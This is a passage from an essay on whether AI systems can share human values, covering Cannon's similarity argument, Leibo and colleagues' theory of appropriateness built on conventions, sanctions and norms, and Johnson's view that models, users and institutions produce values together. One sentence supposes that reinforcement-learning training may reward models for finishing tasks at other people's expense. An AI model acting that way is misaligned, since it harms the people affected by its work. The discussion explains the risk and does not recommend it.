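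The conclusion follows only if beings that find the same things relevant also want the same outcomes. Two farmers in a drought may fight over a well because both find it relevant. Cannon admits that similarity doesn't guarantee safety, since human beings are very similar to one another and have built nuclear weapons. He also notes that an AI more like us might lose the advantages that made people want it. On his account, an AI's body, surroundings, tools and needs would determine what mattered to it. These might make a patient's pain matter to a hospital's AI system without determining what the system should tell the patient.

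### Knowing what is appropriate

Language models have changed this debate because they have learned a lot about what is relevant to people without having bodies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall a problem from 2016 about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Researchers expected such common sense to be hard to specify. A language model can already infer that somebody probably owns the phone, and it can be instructed to behave as a human cleaner would. When such models fail, Leibo and colleagues wrote, it looks more as if they have forgotten which part they are playing. But a model that recognizes that a phone matters to its owner does not necessarily care about the owner. The argument is also less reassuring about models that developers go on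 to train heavily by reinforcement learning, because that training may still reward them for finishing a task at other people's expense.

Leibo and colleagues don't think AI systems need to share a goal with everyone they serve. In their view, societies work because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts between people who want different things. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which depends on context. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be inappropriate for a customer-service one.

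The theory has three main ideas. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything a person says or does that conveys social approval or disapproval. A norm exists when people in general, not only a family or a group of friends, have a convention of approving of some behaviour or disapproving of its opposite. For example, doctors might usually sit down to give bad news just because other doctors do, which is a convention. Sitting becomes a norm when people regularly disapprove of doctors who stand.

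Some norms are explicit rules, but others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone. According to the theory, people follow both kinds largely by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. They take in the situation and do what someone like them would do, which doesn't require ranking outcomes. Leibo and colleagues don't claim to describe what people are really like, and ask readers to judge the theory by its usefulness.

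On this account, what is appropriate for the hospital's system depends on what people in and around the hospital approve and disapprove of. No one person can change that alone, though people acting together can. Between friends or relatives, the history of their relationship matters more. The theory gives designers practical guidance, but it ties the system closely to its community. In Chicago in 1961, a system that was appropriate by this standard would have hidden cancer diagnoses from patients, whereas Grietzer's honest agent would at least have had a reason to object. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. The theory also explains what a system should do without showing that the system values anything, since it could behave appropriately in every setting without caring about anything.

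Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and argues that models, users and institutions produce values together, so a language model's outputs aren't fixed answers stored inside it. She therefore recommends studying the full range of a model's answers instead of scoring single ones. In 2022 she asked LaMDA, a Google model, about the importance of family in several slightly different wordings, and small changes, such as replacing "important" with "unimportant", produced very different answers. Like the students' inconsistent answers about bets, this is evidence against a fixed answer about family in that model, but not against something more general inside it that shapes all its answers. For Johnson, testing the hospital's system in a laboratory wouldn't settle what it valued, because its values would depend partly on what patients asked it and what the hospital did with its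 replies.
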